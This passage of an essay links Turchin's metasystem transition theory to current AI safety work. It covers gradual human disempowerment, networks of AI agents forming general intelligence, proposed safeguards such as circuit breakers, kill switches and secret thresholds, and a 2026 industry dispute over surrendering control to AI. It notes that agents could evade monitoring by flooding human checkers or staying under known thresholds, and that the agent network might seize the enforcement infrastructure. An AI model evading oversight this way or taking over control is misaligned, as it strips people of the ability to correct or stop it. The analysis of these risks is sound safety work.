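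Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to detect the change early, such as tracking AI's share of economic output, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of laws. They would also limit AI's autonomy in some areas, tax its revenues and create AI delegates to argue for people's interests. They admit that limits will mostly be temporary, because the incentive to evade a limit grows with the value it sacrifices. They also admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process, so they have not found Turchin's guarantees either.

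### General intelligence spread across a network

A network of AI agents fits Turchin's theory more closely. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider how agents with different skills might together do everything people routinely do, even if no single agent could. For example, one agent might write a financial report by asking a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse them, then combining the results.

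The coordinating agent controls many subsystems, so this is close to a textbook metasystem transition. Tomašev and colleagues think general intelligence might appear suddenly when someone introduces a better coordinator, and that people might not recognize it immediately. Under Turchin's law of branching growth, too, a controller starts to form before its subsystems multiply, so overseers have some reason to watch for new coordinators early. Tomašev and colleagues similarly propose monitoring the network for stable groups of agents that exchange a lot of information.

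They also allow that no coordinator may be necessary, since agents could buy or borrow one another's skills. Only Heylighen's version of a metasystem would cover that case, because it does not need a separate controller.

People may be parts of such a network too. Tomašev and colleagues describe one possibility in which the agents set the objectives and hire human experts only for narrow tasks or physical work. People would then be something like subprograms in the hierarchy, which reverses the arrangement that Turchin and Joslyn thought too obvious to mention.

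Checking each agent separately would not be enough. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a gap between verifying the safety of individual agents and assuring the safety of the whole system. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon showed the problem while each correctly followed its instructions. One bookseller's program priced a biology book at 0.998 times a rival's price, and the rival's program priced it at 1.271 times the first seller's. Each round of changes multiplied the prices by about 1.27, and the book eventually cost more than $23 million.

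Tomašev and colleagues suggest many practical safeguards for networks of agents, including these:

- Agents trade in a closed environment, and people monitor every channel to the outside.
- Each agent has an identity that nobody can forge and that is tied to a legal owner.
- Agents pay a deposit before risky work and lose it if they cause harm.
- Automatic circuit breakers slow or stop activity when it becomes abnormal.
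- Overseers can stop an agent together with any tasks it has passed to others.

The last two keep open a path for commands that Turchin's theory did not provide. But agents could overwhelm human checkers with requests, or learn to stay just below a known threshold, so Tomašev and colleagues would keep some thresholds secret. A more serious danger is that powerful people, or the network of agents itself, could take over the infrastructure that enforces the rules.

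That danger leads back to Turchin's question. If every controller needs another above it, the stack never ends. Mutual control is one way to avoid this. People could answer to the overseers in some matters but keep the power to dismiss them, so no level would be the highest in every respect. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* applies a similar principle, the separation of powers, to economies of AI agents.

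### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies argued publicly in November 2026 about who should be at the top. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported a debate over whether people should willingly step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mills wrote that some people at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thought sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will". Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quoted his view that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

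The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) reports that, in roughly these words, Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a loss of "agency and control". Anthropic's chief, Dario Amodei, said that AI's ability to improve itself might need limits. By September, Claude was writing over 90 per cent of Anthropic's code.

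Castro separates whether machines should govern people from whether they should do more of people's work and make more of the decisions involved. Turchin made a similar distinction when he gave uncreative work to machines and kept people above them. The distinction is useful but hard to maintain, because an official who cannot check an AI system's analysis will often have little choice but to approve its recommendation.

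Turchin's concern with irreversibility is more useful here. Suppose a parliament lets an AI system set interest rates. The parliament has delegated a task if it can cancel the arrangement and the central bank still has staff who can do the job. Otherwise, it has given up control. Democratic approval, even if unanimous, is not enough, because one majority can make a decision that later majorities cannot undo. Later majorities may not even want to undo it if the system also shapes public opinion.

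### Influence on AI researchers

Turchin's ideas reached AI research partly through Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term "artificial general intelligence" and in 2017 co-founded SingularityNET, a decentralized network for AI services. In his 2000 essay, Goertzel described a discussion the previous November on the Global Brain Group's mailing list. Leor Gruendlinger wanted to keep his autonomy "or at least lose it in stages", perhaps like an insect that moves freely but is committed to its colony. Steve Wishnevsky thought the fear of losing autonomy was exaggerated, because bureaucracies, churches and empires had for thousands of years been consciousnesses larger and longer-lasting than people.

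Goertzel replied that a bureaucracy is much less intensely conscious than a person. For him, the key question was how much control the new system would have. It might be only an unusual kind of social institution, or it might invade people's minds and turn them into something no longer human. By 1999, Turchin's followers were openly discussing how much autonomy people would lose, but Goertzel's account describes no way for people to regain it.

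The connection to present safety research is weak. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2019 paper on decentralized AI by Gabriel Montes and Goertzel as one of several precedents for intelligence distributed across a network, but they do not cite Turchin or Heylighen. Kulveit and colleagues do not mention Turchin when they discuss related work by philosophers, economists and AI researchers. They and Turchin therefore seem to have arrived at similar warnings independently.

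Agüera y Arcas credits Turchin and considers his metasystem transition very similar to the biologists' major transitions, of which he treats AI as the latest. He also argues that AI models "are human intelligence" because they condense what humanity collectively knows. This resembles Turchin's belief that a superintelligence made of people would share their goals. A model's knowledge comes from humans, which explains many of its abilities but does not determine how it will use them or who can overrule it.
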